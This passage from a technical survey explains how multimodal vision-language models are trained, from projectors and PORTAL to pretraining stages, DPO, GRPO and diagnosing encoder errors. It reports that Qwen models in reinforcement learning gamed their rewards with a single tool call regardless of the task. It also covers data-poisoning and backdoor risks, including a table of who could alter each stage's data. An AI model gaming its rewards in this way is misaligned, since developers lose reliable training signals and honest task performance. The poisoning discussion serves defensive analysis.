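| 100% | 38.2 | 35.7 | 15.7 |

A tenth of the pairs gave 85 per cent of the average gain, and a fifth gave 93 per cent. Reading improved more slowly, with a tenth of the pairs giving only 62 per cent of the gain on scanned documents.

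Next, the researchers returned to Vicuna-7B and trained two projectors from the same random start, one on the 558,000 pairs and one on the collection of 1.2 million. They blended the weights:

$$W_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,W_A + \alpha\,W_B.$$

Every blend tested beat both originals on average, and an equal mixture ($\alpha = 0.5$) did best. But blending failed for two projectors trained on the same data from different random starts. Both originals scored about 80 on CIDEr, a captioning measure, and the equal mixture scored 0.7.

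A likely reason is that the order of a projector's 4,096 intermediate numbers is arbitrary. Two projectors can do the same job with those numbers in a different order, and averaging the two projectors position by position would then mix unrelated quantities. Projectors trained from the same starting point keep roughly the same order. Many different projectors therefore work, but most can't be averaged with each other.

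### A projector without training

If so many projectors work, training may not be needed to find one. Gröger and colleagues computed one directly from summary statistics, with a method they call PORTAL. They passed 1,024 photographs without captions through the encoder and recorded the average patch vector, the 512 directions in which the patch vectors vary most, and the amount of variation along each. They recorded the same statistics for the language model's table of word embeddings. The first layer of the projector is then

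$$W_1 = V_t\,\text{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s}\right)V_s^\top, \qquad b_1 = \mu_t - W_1\mu_s.$$

The subscripts $s$ and $t$ stand for the image side and the text side. $V$ holds the directions, $\sigma$ is the spread along each direction, and $\mu$ is the average. The second layer starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged.

Suppose that, along one direction, the image vectors average 10 with a typical deviation of 4, and the word embeddings average 0 with a typical deviation of 0.02. An image value of 14 is one deviation above average, so PORTAL turns it into 0.02. The whole calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

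PORTAL pairs the direction of greatest variation among image vectors with the direction of greatest variation among word embeddings, regardless of what either direction represents. The formula does nothing to move a picture of a truck towards the word "truck", so the model has to learn that connection during instruction tuning.

PORTAL was tested with seven combinations of encoder and language model, using identical instruction tuning each time. The table gives averages over 16 benchmarks.

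| Language model and encoder | Trained projector | Random projector | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLIP | 41.6 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, CLIP | 37.6 | 37.7 | 39.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, CLIP | 43.8 | 40.5 | 42.2 |

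PORTAL beat the trained projector in three combinations and came within 1.6 points of it in the other four. However, in the three it won, a random projector did about as well as the trained one, so PORTAL had a weak standard to beat. The SigLIP results are more impressive because a random projector scored 8.5 points below the trained one, and PORTAL recovered nearly all of that difference.

PORTAL trailed the trained projector most on reading. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 18.9 on scanned documents, while the trained projector scored 23.0. Gröger and colleagues suspect that summary statistics miss how characters are laid out. More instruction tuning may make up for this. After tuning on 3.2 million examples, PORTAL scored 1.18 points higher than the trained projector on the reading benchmarks.

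The paper's explanation of why PORTAL works is less convincing than its results. The language models it tested rescale vectors before computing attention scores, so the scores depend on the vectors' directions and not their lengths. The researchers measured how widely the directions vary, using the standard deviation of the cosine between pairs of vectors. Across many images, PORTAL lowered this from 0.23 to about 0.10, closer to the 0.06 of Vicuna's word embeddings. But the language model processes only one image at a time in these tests, and within a single image the standard deviation fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Something else must account for most of the benefit, perhaps the matching of averages and overall scale.

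### Do the results settle the dispute?

Gröger and colleagues argue that projector training only has to move the image vectors into a region that the language model can work with. On this view, skipping the stage was harmless in *Prismatic VLMs* because the vectors were already in such a region. This view would also imply that more data helped in *Cambrian-1* only until the vectors reached that region, and that resolution and the mix of data mattered more than the connector in *MM1* because they have more effect on where the vectors end up.

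Gröger and colleagues' explanation of the *Prismatic VLMs* result conflicts with their own measurements. They found that a random projector doesn't change the spread of directions, and Karamcheti and colleagues started from a random projector. Both groups also used CLIP, Vicuna 1.5 7B and the same instruction data, yet skipping the projector-training stage slightly improved one group's results and lowered the other's by 3.1 points.

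Differences in training and testing are a more likely cause. Karamcheti and colleagues, unlike Gröger and colleagues, capped the size of the gradient, which limits the damage that a randomly initialized projector can do to the language model early in training. Karamcheti and colleagues also used four benchmarks on locating objects and none on scanned documents. Both groups saw a loss on TextVQA. The 7B model of Karamcheti and colleagues lost one to two points, depending on the version of the test, while Gröger and colleagues reported a loss of 4.5 points.

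The results in *Cambrian-1* partly fit this account. The smaller DFN-CLIP encoder gained 6.8 points from the first 558,000 pairs and only 0.4 more from the set of 1.2 million, as the account predicts. But OpenAI's CLIP gained more from the larger set, 1.5 points against 0.7. The two sets have different captions, so Tong and colleagues can't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality. Gröger and colleagues compared the same two sets and saw no advantage for the larger one, but they used a language model a fifth the size.

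*MM1* has little bearing on the question. McKinzie and colleagues compared connector designs and didn't test whether a projector needs training of its own.

Projector training appears to give the language model usable image vectors before its own weights start to change, and developers can achieve this in other ways. Molmo's developers let the connector reach its full learning rate after 200 steps, but the other parts only after 2,000. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that a gradual change in the data mixture made connector training unnecessary, though the model's developers kept the stage because it did no harm. How much performance a model loses without any such measure depends on the encoder, the language model and the training settings.

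These findings also affect how much a developer has to trust projectors trained by other people. Some people publish trained projectors separately for others to build on, as the *llava-v1.5-llama-3-8b-pretrain Model Card* shows. These files can contain backdoors, which a later section covers. A developer who doubts a published projector can compute a replacement from their own photographs before instruction tuning begins. With Vicuna and CLIP, PORTAL followed by training on about 4,000 captions matched the projector trained on all 558,000, and a small team could check 4,000 captions by hand. Replacing the projector after instruction tuning is harder because the language model has already adapted to the old one.

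## In what order are the parts trained, and on what data?

The encoder and the language model are usually trained already, so developers have to choose which weights to update, in what order, and on what data.

LLaVA set the pattern in 2023 with the two stages described earlier, projector training on captions and then instruction tuning. For the original model's first stage, Liu and colleagues selected 595,000 captioned images from CC3M, a public web collection. They turned each pair into a short exchange, a randomly chosen request to describe the image followed by the original caption as the correct answer. In the second stage, they trained on the 158,000 instructions three times.

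The recipe remains common in experiments, such as those in *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) and *Byte Language Models* (2026), but companies building models for release now use more stages and far more data.

### Image instructions from a text-only model

In 2023 the web had plenty of captioned images but few questions about images paired with good answers, so Liu and colleagues had a text-only GPT-4 write the questions and answers. GPT-4 worked from captions and object positions in COCO, a public collection of photographs that people had already labelled.

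GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples about images. People wrote only a few samples to show it what was wanted. For a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of entries such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]", which give the edges of a box as fractions of the image's width and height. From these it wrote a conversation, a detailed description, and a question about the challenges the people faced that required some reasoning to answer.

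GPT-4 had to answer as if it could see the photograph, so it sometimes filled gaps in the captions with guesses. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimated that in LLaVA's set, 28.1 per cent of sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph, 36.0 per cent gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7 per cent gave an object a wrong property, such as its colour. These figures are rough because an object detector and an image-text matching model did the checking, and both make mistakes.

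The errors carried over into models. When Yu and colleagues tuned MiniGPT-4 on LLaVA's set, its general performance improved, but it also described more things that weren't there. To repair the set, they had three multimodal models answer a question about each claim, and removed the claim if most of the answers contradicted it. This cut the share of sentences that mentioned nonexistent objects to 8.3 per cent. Many of the false claims involved objects that often appear together, such as cars and roads, so they also added images of objects in unusual settings. Training on the repaired and enlarged set reduced hallucinations by 44.6 per cent compared with training on the original.

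Giving the writing model the image doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used both GPT-4 and GPT-4V, which accepts images, and still warns that hallucinations and biases can pass into the data.

Even accurate instructions can be poor training material if a model can answer them without the image. For example, a language model can guess "white" when asked "What colour is the snow on the road?" *V-GIFT* (2026) proposes an easy remedy, mixing in tasks that a model can't solve from text alone. In one of them, a program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asks for the angle. Adding such tasks, equal to 10 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction set, improved almost all scores on tests of visual perception. The gains remained when the comparison model trained for the same number of steps.

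### Pretraining in Qwen3-VL

Qwen3-VL's developers used about 2.2 trillion tokens before instruction tuning began. Their further training of SigLIP 2, mentioned earlier, prepared it for images of different sizes. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* then describes four stages of pretraining on images and text together:

- **Stage 0** is the merger-only training described earlier. Its 67 billion tokens consist of captioned images, pictures of known people, places and things, and images containing text.
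- **Stage 1** trains all the weights on about 1 trillion tokens. It adds web pages and books that mix text with pictures, questions about images, science exercises and some video. Text-only examples help preserve the language model's existing abilities.
- **Stage 2** uses about another trillion tokens and raises the maximum length of a training sequence from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens. It has more text, more video and more examples of operating software.
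- **Stage 3** uses 100 billion tokens, with sequences of up to 262,144. Most of the emphasis is on long videos and documents.

Longer sequences take more compute, which is one reason to leave them until the end. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar order for a later model that also accepts audio. Its developers kept the language model fixed while they trained the connectors and then the encoders, before moving on to about 4 trillion tokens of mixed data.

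The total number of training tokens overstates how much text a model learns to produce. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 billion tokens for the main pretraining stage, but the loss was computed on only 4 billion of them. The rest were visual tokens, questions and other context.

Much of Qwen3-VL's caption data came from the web, but a version of the older Qwen2.5-VL-32B rewrote the captions, using both the image and the original text. If a photograph of a truck had the caption "Great deal, call now", the new caption might describe the truck's colour and surroundings. Rewriting could also remove a false caption that an attacker had posted, but a plausible false detail, such as the wrong make of truck, might survive because the rewriting model also uses the original text.

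### Training everything at once or freezing the encoder

The developers of STEP3-VL-10B skipped the projector stage. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a single pretraining stage in which all the weights change from the first step. The model joins an encoder with 1.8 billion weights to Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from text. Training used 1.2 trillion tokens, with a higher-quality mixture for the last 300 billion. (Mixing images in while the language model itself is first learning is a different approach, which a later section covers.)

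In StepFun's tests, STEP3-VL-10B scored 64.08 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult university-level questions with images, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.94 per cent. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of training order because the two models also differ in their encoders, data and reinforcement learning.

Google took the opposite approach in most of its Gemma 4 models, keeping the vision encoder frozen in every version except the 12B, which doesn't have one (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The 31B model still scored 76.9 per cent on MMMU-Pro, so a model can achieve strong results with a frozen encoder. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a Google model that produces vectors for tasks such as search. It calls the evidence mixed on freezing encoders in multimodal language models, but reports that training the Gemma 4 encoder further brought large gains for the embedding model.

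Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, froze the language model as well. They trained only a projector of about 50 million weights, which connected Kimi K2.6's encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights. On MMMU-Pro, the combined model scored 56.8 per cent with images and 42.3 per cent without them, where random guessing would give 12.2 per cent. The projector had been trained only on single images, and on questions that compare several images, access to the images raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, to 39.6 per cent.

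GLM-5.2 is more than 20 times the size of Gemma 4 31B, yet it scored 20 points lower on MMMU-Pro. This suggests that freezing the language model hurts performance more than freezing the encoder does, although Google also trained on far more data.

### Supervised tuning and distillation

After pretraining, a model can describe images but may not follow instructions well. Supervised tuning trains it on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. Qwen3-VL's developers used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. For the version that writes out its reasoning, they discarded any illustrated mathematics problem that a text-only Qwen3 model could solve without the picture. StepFun began with nine text examples for every multimodal one, then moved to an equal mix.

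A small feature of the answers in the tuning data can change a model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues left the reasoning section empty in all their tuning examples. The finished system then tended to answer without reasoning, although GLM-5.2's weights hadn't changed. The projector alone had learned to produce visual tokens that suppressed reasoning.

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. Qwen3-VL's smaller models first learned from answers that teacher models had written. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives "red" a probability of 0.7 and "orange" 0.2, the student learns that "orange" is a reasonable second choice, which a single correct answer wouldn't show. The developers trained only the language model at this stage, using only text, but they report that reasoning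 about images improved too.

### Preference optimisation

Supervised tuning shows a model good answers without showing it which of its own answers are bad. Preference optimisation uses pairs. For a photograph $I$ and the question $q$, "How many trucks are there?", a pair might contain a correct answer $y^+$ and a wrong one $y^-$. The loss in a common method, Direct Preference Optimization, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid I,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,q)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid I,q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,q)}\right]\right).$$

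Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being trained, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy made at the start, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function used in SigLIP's loss. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly changes relative to the copy affect the loss. At first the two models agree, so the loss is 0.693. If the correct answer becomes twice as likely and the wrong one half as likely, the bracket equals 1.386, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.626.

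*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an open NVIDIA model trained with both this loss and a second one that treats each answer separately as good or bad. The developers generated several answers to each question about an image and labeled each answer by whether its final result was correct. People didn't need to compare the answers, but any error in the reference result would reverse the label.

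### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well for questions about images whose answer is a number, a multiple-choice letter or the position of a click, because a program can check those answers.

Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LoopVL*, used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers the same question several times. Each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

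$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose the model answers "How many wheels are visible?" eight times and is right twice. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for the others, within limits on the size of each change.

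If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore select questions by difficulty. Qwen3-VL's developers sampled 16 answers to each question from a strong model and removed the questions it always got wrong, leaving about 30,000 covering text and images. For each model in training, they also removed questions it answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

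Rewards can also be partial. If a model has to draw a box around a truck, StepFun's program can divide the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 by 50 pixels and the model's is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 4,000 pixels and the total area is 6,000, so the score is 0.67. StepFun ran 1,400 rounds of reinforcement learning with the encoder frozen.

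Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to the projector alone. They turned 16,384 mathematics problems into pictures, so the system had to read each picture to solve the problem. The reward was 0.5 for a correct answer and another 0.5 for writing some reasoning in the required format. This training restored the reasoning that supervised tuning had suppressed.

Answers to open-ended requests are harder to check, so the Qwen team used other Qwen models to judge Qwen3-VL's answers, while StepFun trained a judge to compare each answer with one from a stronger model. A model can learn to earn rewards without doing the intended work. In the Qwen team's early experiments with image tools, such as one for examining part of a picture, models drifted towards making a single tool call regardless of the task. That was enough to earn the rewards for the final answer and the reasoning. The team then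 added a reward based on how many calls the task should need. The same training methods can also teach refusals, which a later section covers.

### Who could alter the data

The table follows Qwen3-VL where possible, but uses CLIP for encoder pretraining and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni for preference optimisation. The developers don't list who could alter their data, so the fifth column is inferred from the data's sources.

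| Stage | Weights that change | Data | Where it comes from | Who could alter it | Filtering reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder pretraining | Encoder | 400 million image-text pairs | Public websites | Site owners and people who post there | Match with a list of search terms; limit on pairs per term |
| Stage 0 | Mergers | 67 billion tokens of captions, knowledge and text in images | Web images; captions and labels from models | Site owners; anyone who controls the labelling models | Removal of duplicates and of text that doesn't fit the image |
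| Stage 1 | All | About 1 trillion tokens, including web pages, books and exercises | Websites, public datasets, generated examples | Site owners and dataset publishers | Removal of advertisements, clickbait and harmful pages |
| Stage 2 | All | About 1 trillion tokens, with more video and software tasks | Video collections; recorded and generated sessions | Suppliers of videos; anyone who controls the generating models | Balancing of video sources; format checks on some generated sessions |
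| Stage 3 | All | 100 billion tokens of long documents, video and text | Web PDFs, internal documents, video collections | People who post PDFs; staff with access | Minimum page count and share of images for long books |
| Supervised tuning | Language model and connector, sometimes the encoder | About 1.2 million examples | Public datasets, web material, generated answers | Dataset contributors; anyone who controls the writing model | Rules against repetition and harmful content; scores from reward models |
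| Distillation | Language model | Text prompts and a teacher's outputs | Stronger models | Anyone who controls the teacher or the prompts | None described for this step |
| Preference optimisation | Usually the language model, sometimes other parts | Correct and wrong answers about images | The model's own attempts | Anyone who can change the reference results | Sorting by correctness |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually the language model, sometimes other parts | About 30,000 questions | Public and private problem sets | Contributors to those sets; anyone who controls a judge | Removal of questions that are too easy or too hard |

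Most of these filters remove low-quality or harmful material. They may catch a crude attack, but a harmless-looking picture with a believable false caption could pass all of them. StepFun's pretraining data includes LAION and COYO, two public collections of web addresses and captions, so the risk from expired domains described earlier applies to them. Relying on one collection can also create a single point of failure. Qian and colleagues took all 49 billion tokens for their main multimodal training stage from one public dataset.

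Developers now use other models at almost every stage of training. NVIDIA's team used Qwen3-VL to relabel noisy examples and collected written reasoning from Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. For Lee and colleagues' projector, Kimi-K3 wrote the questions and answers for supervised tuning, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the reference answers for reinforcement learning and judged the results. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes the same practice for preference pairs, reward models and repairing weak labels. Shapourian and colleagues note that many competitive open models still rely heavily on data from closed ones.

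An error in one popular teacher can therefore spread to models from several companies, and checking where the images came from wouldn't reveal it. Using a model to check the data helps less if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the data. For Qwen3-VL, versions of Qwen2.5-VL rewrote captions, labelled text in images, screened questions and scored answers. If those versions consistently misread a certain kind of sign, they could write the wrong label and later approve it.

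## Which errors does the model inherit from its encoder?

Multimodal models make many mistakes without being attacked. Suppose a model describes a right-facing truck as facing left. The encoder may never have recorded the direction, the connector may have lost it, or the language model may have failed to use it. The wrong answer alone is rarely enough to tell which of these happened. Researchers first blamed the encoder for several errors that they have since traced to later parts of the model.

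### Different images with similar features

CLIP's matching loss does little to make the encoder record details that captions leave out, such as whether a truck points left or right. To find images affected by this, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two image collections for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. They used 150 of these pairs to build MMVP, a test of 300 simple questions about the visible differences, such as which way a dog is facing.

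A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. People answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing. LLaVA-1.5 scored below 25 per cent, which can happen when a model gives the same answer for both images.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-style encoders improved on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. Across the nine kinds, LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly where CLIP did badly, with a correlation above 0.7. This is only weak evidence that CLIP caused LLaVA's errors, because there are just nine data points and some kinds of question may be hard for any model. More persuasively, when the researchers replaced part of LLaVA's CLIP features with DINOv2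 features, its MMVP score rose, although it became worse at following instructions. The encoder therefore did limit the original model, at least with LLaVA's modest amount of training.

Two similar vectors can still differ in the detail that a question asks about. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that images with opposite labels may share enough other content to justify similar vectors. MMVP's image pairs were also chosen by comparing one vector per image, whereas LLaVA receives 576 patch vectors. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) describes earlier work that traced some of CLIP's apparent limits to pooling each image into one vector and to CLIP's weak text encoder.

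A language model can also extract more from the vectors than CLIP's matching does. *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025) explains that CLIP compares only the angle between two vectors, while a language model can combine features in more complicated ways. This helps explain the finding in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) that multimodal models can outperform CLIP while using the same encoder.

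### Written labels and social bias

In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand name, so reading those words helps CLIP find the right caption. The loss does not depend on whether a word describes the object it is attached to.

Misleading labels affect finished models too. SCAM, a 2025 benchmark of photographs of objects with misleading words attached, reported that a multimodal model's vulnerability depended partly on its encoder and that larger language models reduced it. A later section covers labels that contain instructions.

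Social bias can enter through captions in a similar way. If photographs of one group more often have captions about crime, the matching loss moves those photographs closer to words about crime. Radford and colleagues had CLIP label portraits from a list that included crime-related and non-human terms. CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5 per cent of the portraits of men and 9.8 per cent of those of women. It gave non-human labels to about 14 per cent of the portraits of Black people and fewer than 8 per cent of those of people in every other racial group. The results depended on the list, and adding "child" to it sharply reduced these errors for young people.

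In 2024, researchers at Intel and Canada's National Research Council tested finished models, including LLaVA, with generated pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race, gender or body type. These differences affected how toxic the models' text was and how often it described the person as competent. The encoder may not be responsible, because language models also learn stereotypes from text. Swapping encoders while keeping the language model and training data the same would help separate the two sources. These tests also predate current models.

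### Unfamiliar images

CLIP did poorly on satellite images and at finding tumours in images of tissue. It recognised only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in a standard test, fewer than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. Radford and colleagues attributed this to their web data, which contained almost no similar digits. They also took their search terms from English Wikipedia, so the data favoured English captions. Newer models cover more scripts, but unevenly. Qwen3-VL read text in images with more than 70 per cent accuracy in 32 of the 39 languages its developers tested.

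Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to put a limit on how much a model can lose when its inputs differ from its instruction-tuning data. They started from mutual information, which measures how much an input (an image and a question) reveals about the answer. Suppose the mutual information between inputs and a model's answers is 2.0 for everyday photographs and 1.0 for medical scans. The model may be worse on scans, or answers about scans may simply vary less. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the mutual information between the inputs and the correct answers:

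$$\text{EMI}(P) = I(P_X \otimes P_\theta) - I(P_{XY}).$$

EMI stands for effective mutual information. $P$ is the familiar data, $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the correct answer. The first term uses the model's answers, and the second uses the correct ones. If the second term is 2.2 for photographs and 1.1 for scans, the EMI is −0.2 for photographs and −0.1 for scans, so by this measure the model is no worse on scans than on photographs.

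The main bound limits how far EMI can fall between familiar data $P$ and unfamiliar data $Q$:

$$\text{EMI}(P)-\text{EMI}(Q) \le \hat{H}\left(\sqrt{D(P_v,Q_v)}+\sqrt{D(P_t,Q_t)}\right)+8\Delta^{1/4}.$$

$D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The subscripts $v$ and $t$ stand for images and questions. $\hat{H}$ is the largest combined uncertainty of the correct answer and the model's answer for any input. $\Delta$ is an upper bound on how far the overall distribution of the model's answers is from that of the correct answers, on both sets of data. The possible loss grows as the images or questions become more unusual.

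This version assumes that the relationships between images, questions and correct answers stay the same. A more general version adds terms for changes in those relationships, but Oh and colleagues tested only the simpler one.

The experiments tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The 34 artificial shifts involved blurring photographs or adding frost to them, and putting typing errors or replacement words in the questions. The 27 natural shifts involved more varied photographs and questions translated into six languages. The estimated loss correlated with the estimated bound at 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones. EMI also tended to be higher when GPT-4 more often preferred the model's answers to reference answers.

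The bound is therefore better at ranking shifts by severity than at guaranteeing a small loss. If $\Delta$ is only 0.01, the last term adds about 2.5 even when the inputs haven't changed, which is more than all the mutual information in the example above. The experiments didn't include medical or satellite images, and translating a question doesn't test whether a model can read another script in a picture. The bound also applies to the model as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which part failed.

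### How reliable are current models?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent broad test of simple errors. It has 544 questions, 316 of them with images, in 136 groups of four similar questions. One question is how many coffee mugs have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The strict score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total.

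| Model | Correct on one try | Strict score, all groups | Strict score, mathematics and algorithms | Strict score, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 70.3% | 26.1% |

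GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated on a few questions. It therefore gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4 per cent of the time, compared with the 70 per cent expected from its 97.8 per cent success rate if errors were random. Models from different companies also failed some of the same questions. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question at least once.

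About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and Gemini 4 Carbon's classifications matched in 84 per cent of cases. Both models were given only the image, question and answers, so the label "visual perception" doesn't mean that the encoder caused the error.

Extra reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score on mathematics and algorithms fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent, while its vision score fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent.

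Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Most of the image questions used pictures generated by Gemini. No category separately tests the effects of misleading labels or social bias. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy.

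### Finding the part that failed

When researchers have a model's weights, they can test each part with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover a fact from the vectors at one point in the model. If the encoder lost the fact, a probe on its output should fail. If the connector lost it, a probe should succeed before the connector and fail after it. If both probes succeed but the model answers wrongly, the problem is in the language model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues used probes at all three stages in *Response Wide Shut?* (2025).

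A failed probe only suggests that the information is missing, since a stronger probe might find it. Even when a probe shows that the information is present, the language model may not use it.

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of coloured squares and asked them to write the number assigned to each square's colour. On a 12 by 12 grid with three colours, Qwen3-VL-8B got 35 per cent of the squares right, where guessing would get about a third. Yet a probe on its encoder recovered every square of a 32 by 32 grid, so the encoder hadn't caused the failure. The model's accuracy fell towards the right and bottom of the grid, which suggests that it was losing track of its position as it wrote.

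Denser grids exposed a limit in the encoder. On a 48-by-48 grid, the probe recovered 72 per cent of squares from Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder and 99 per cent from InternVL3.5-8B's. On a 64-by-64 grid, where each patch contained four squares, it recovered 55 and 69 per cent. Squares split between patches were harder to recover, so an object's alignment with the patches can affect how well the encoder records it. The same limit may affect small print and crowded charts.

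*Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether each image kept the same nearest neighbours after passing through the connector. In LLaVA, at most 62 per cent of the neighbours stayed the same, and in Qwen2.5-VL only about 10 per cent did. But a change in neighbours doesn't necessarily make the vectors worse. When the vectors were used to find photographs of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's worked better after the connector than before it, while LLaVA's worked worse.

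Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. In LLaVA, answers tended to be worse when the patches needed for the answer were hard to reconstruct, but there was no clear relationship in Qwen2.5-VL. These results suggest that some connectors lose useful details, but the evidence is weaker than for the encoder. A complicated image might be hard both to reconstruct and to answer questions about, and the reconstruction network may fail to recover details that the connector kept.

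**The language model.** The clearest example of information that reaches the language model and goes unused comes from video. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way Did It Move?*, showed LLaVA-Video-7B a single shape moving left, right, up or down. They placed probes at several points:

| Where the direction was read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder output | 99.8% |
| Projector output | 96.5% |
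| Language model's last position before the answer | 95.3% |
| The model's own answer | 27.6% |

Guessing would score 25 per cent. The researchers then trained the projector and a small set of added weights in the language model on 100,000 synthetic videos, leaving the encoder frozen. Accuracy on new videos of the same kind rose to 99.7 per cent. They estimated that less than 1 per cent of LLaVA-Video's original training examples depended on the direction of motion, so the model had received little training in describing it. The improvement didn't fully carry over to cut-out photographs of objects moving across real backgrounds.

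*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. Qwen3-VL-8B had to choose which of four shapes in a second image matched a marked shape in the first. The model was right 41 per cent of the time, while a probe at the position where the model produced its answer was right 64 per cent of the time. Removing or strengthening the signal that the probe read changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so the model's answer didn't depend on that signal.

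The same model failed for a different reason when it had to match corresponding points on two different objects of the same kind. The visual tokens contained the information, but it didn't reach the answer position. Training 0.02 per cent of the weights, all in the language model's attention layers, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. The encoder was unchanged, so it must already have supplied much of the information needed for the task.

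Other experiments with still images also suggest that the language model is a source of errors. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes before and after the projector achieved at least 99.47 per cent accuracy on two simple geometry tasks that models often failed. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues found in *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) that visual information stayed about as easy to recover throughout the language model as at the encoder. Adjusting the prompt helped only a little, but training the language model helped substantially.

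A model's failure to react to a change in the image is harder to interpret. Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that mattered to the question. In 83 cases chosen because Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed, probes on the encoders of six models detected the blur with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the models' most likely first token changed in 2 to 11 per cent. However, an encoder can register that a truck is blurred without preserving the detail needed to answer. The truck may also still be recognisable, in which case the answer shouldn't change. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL-8B made fewer errors on the questions where blurring affected it least (15 per cent) than on those where blurring affected it most (25 per cent).

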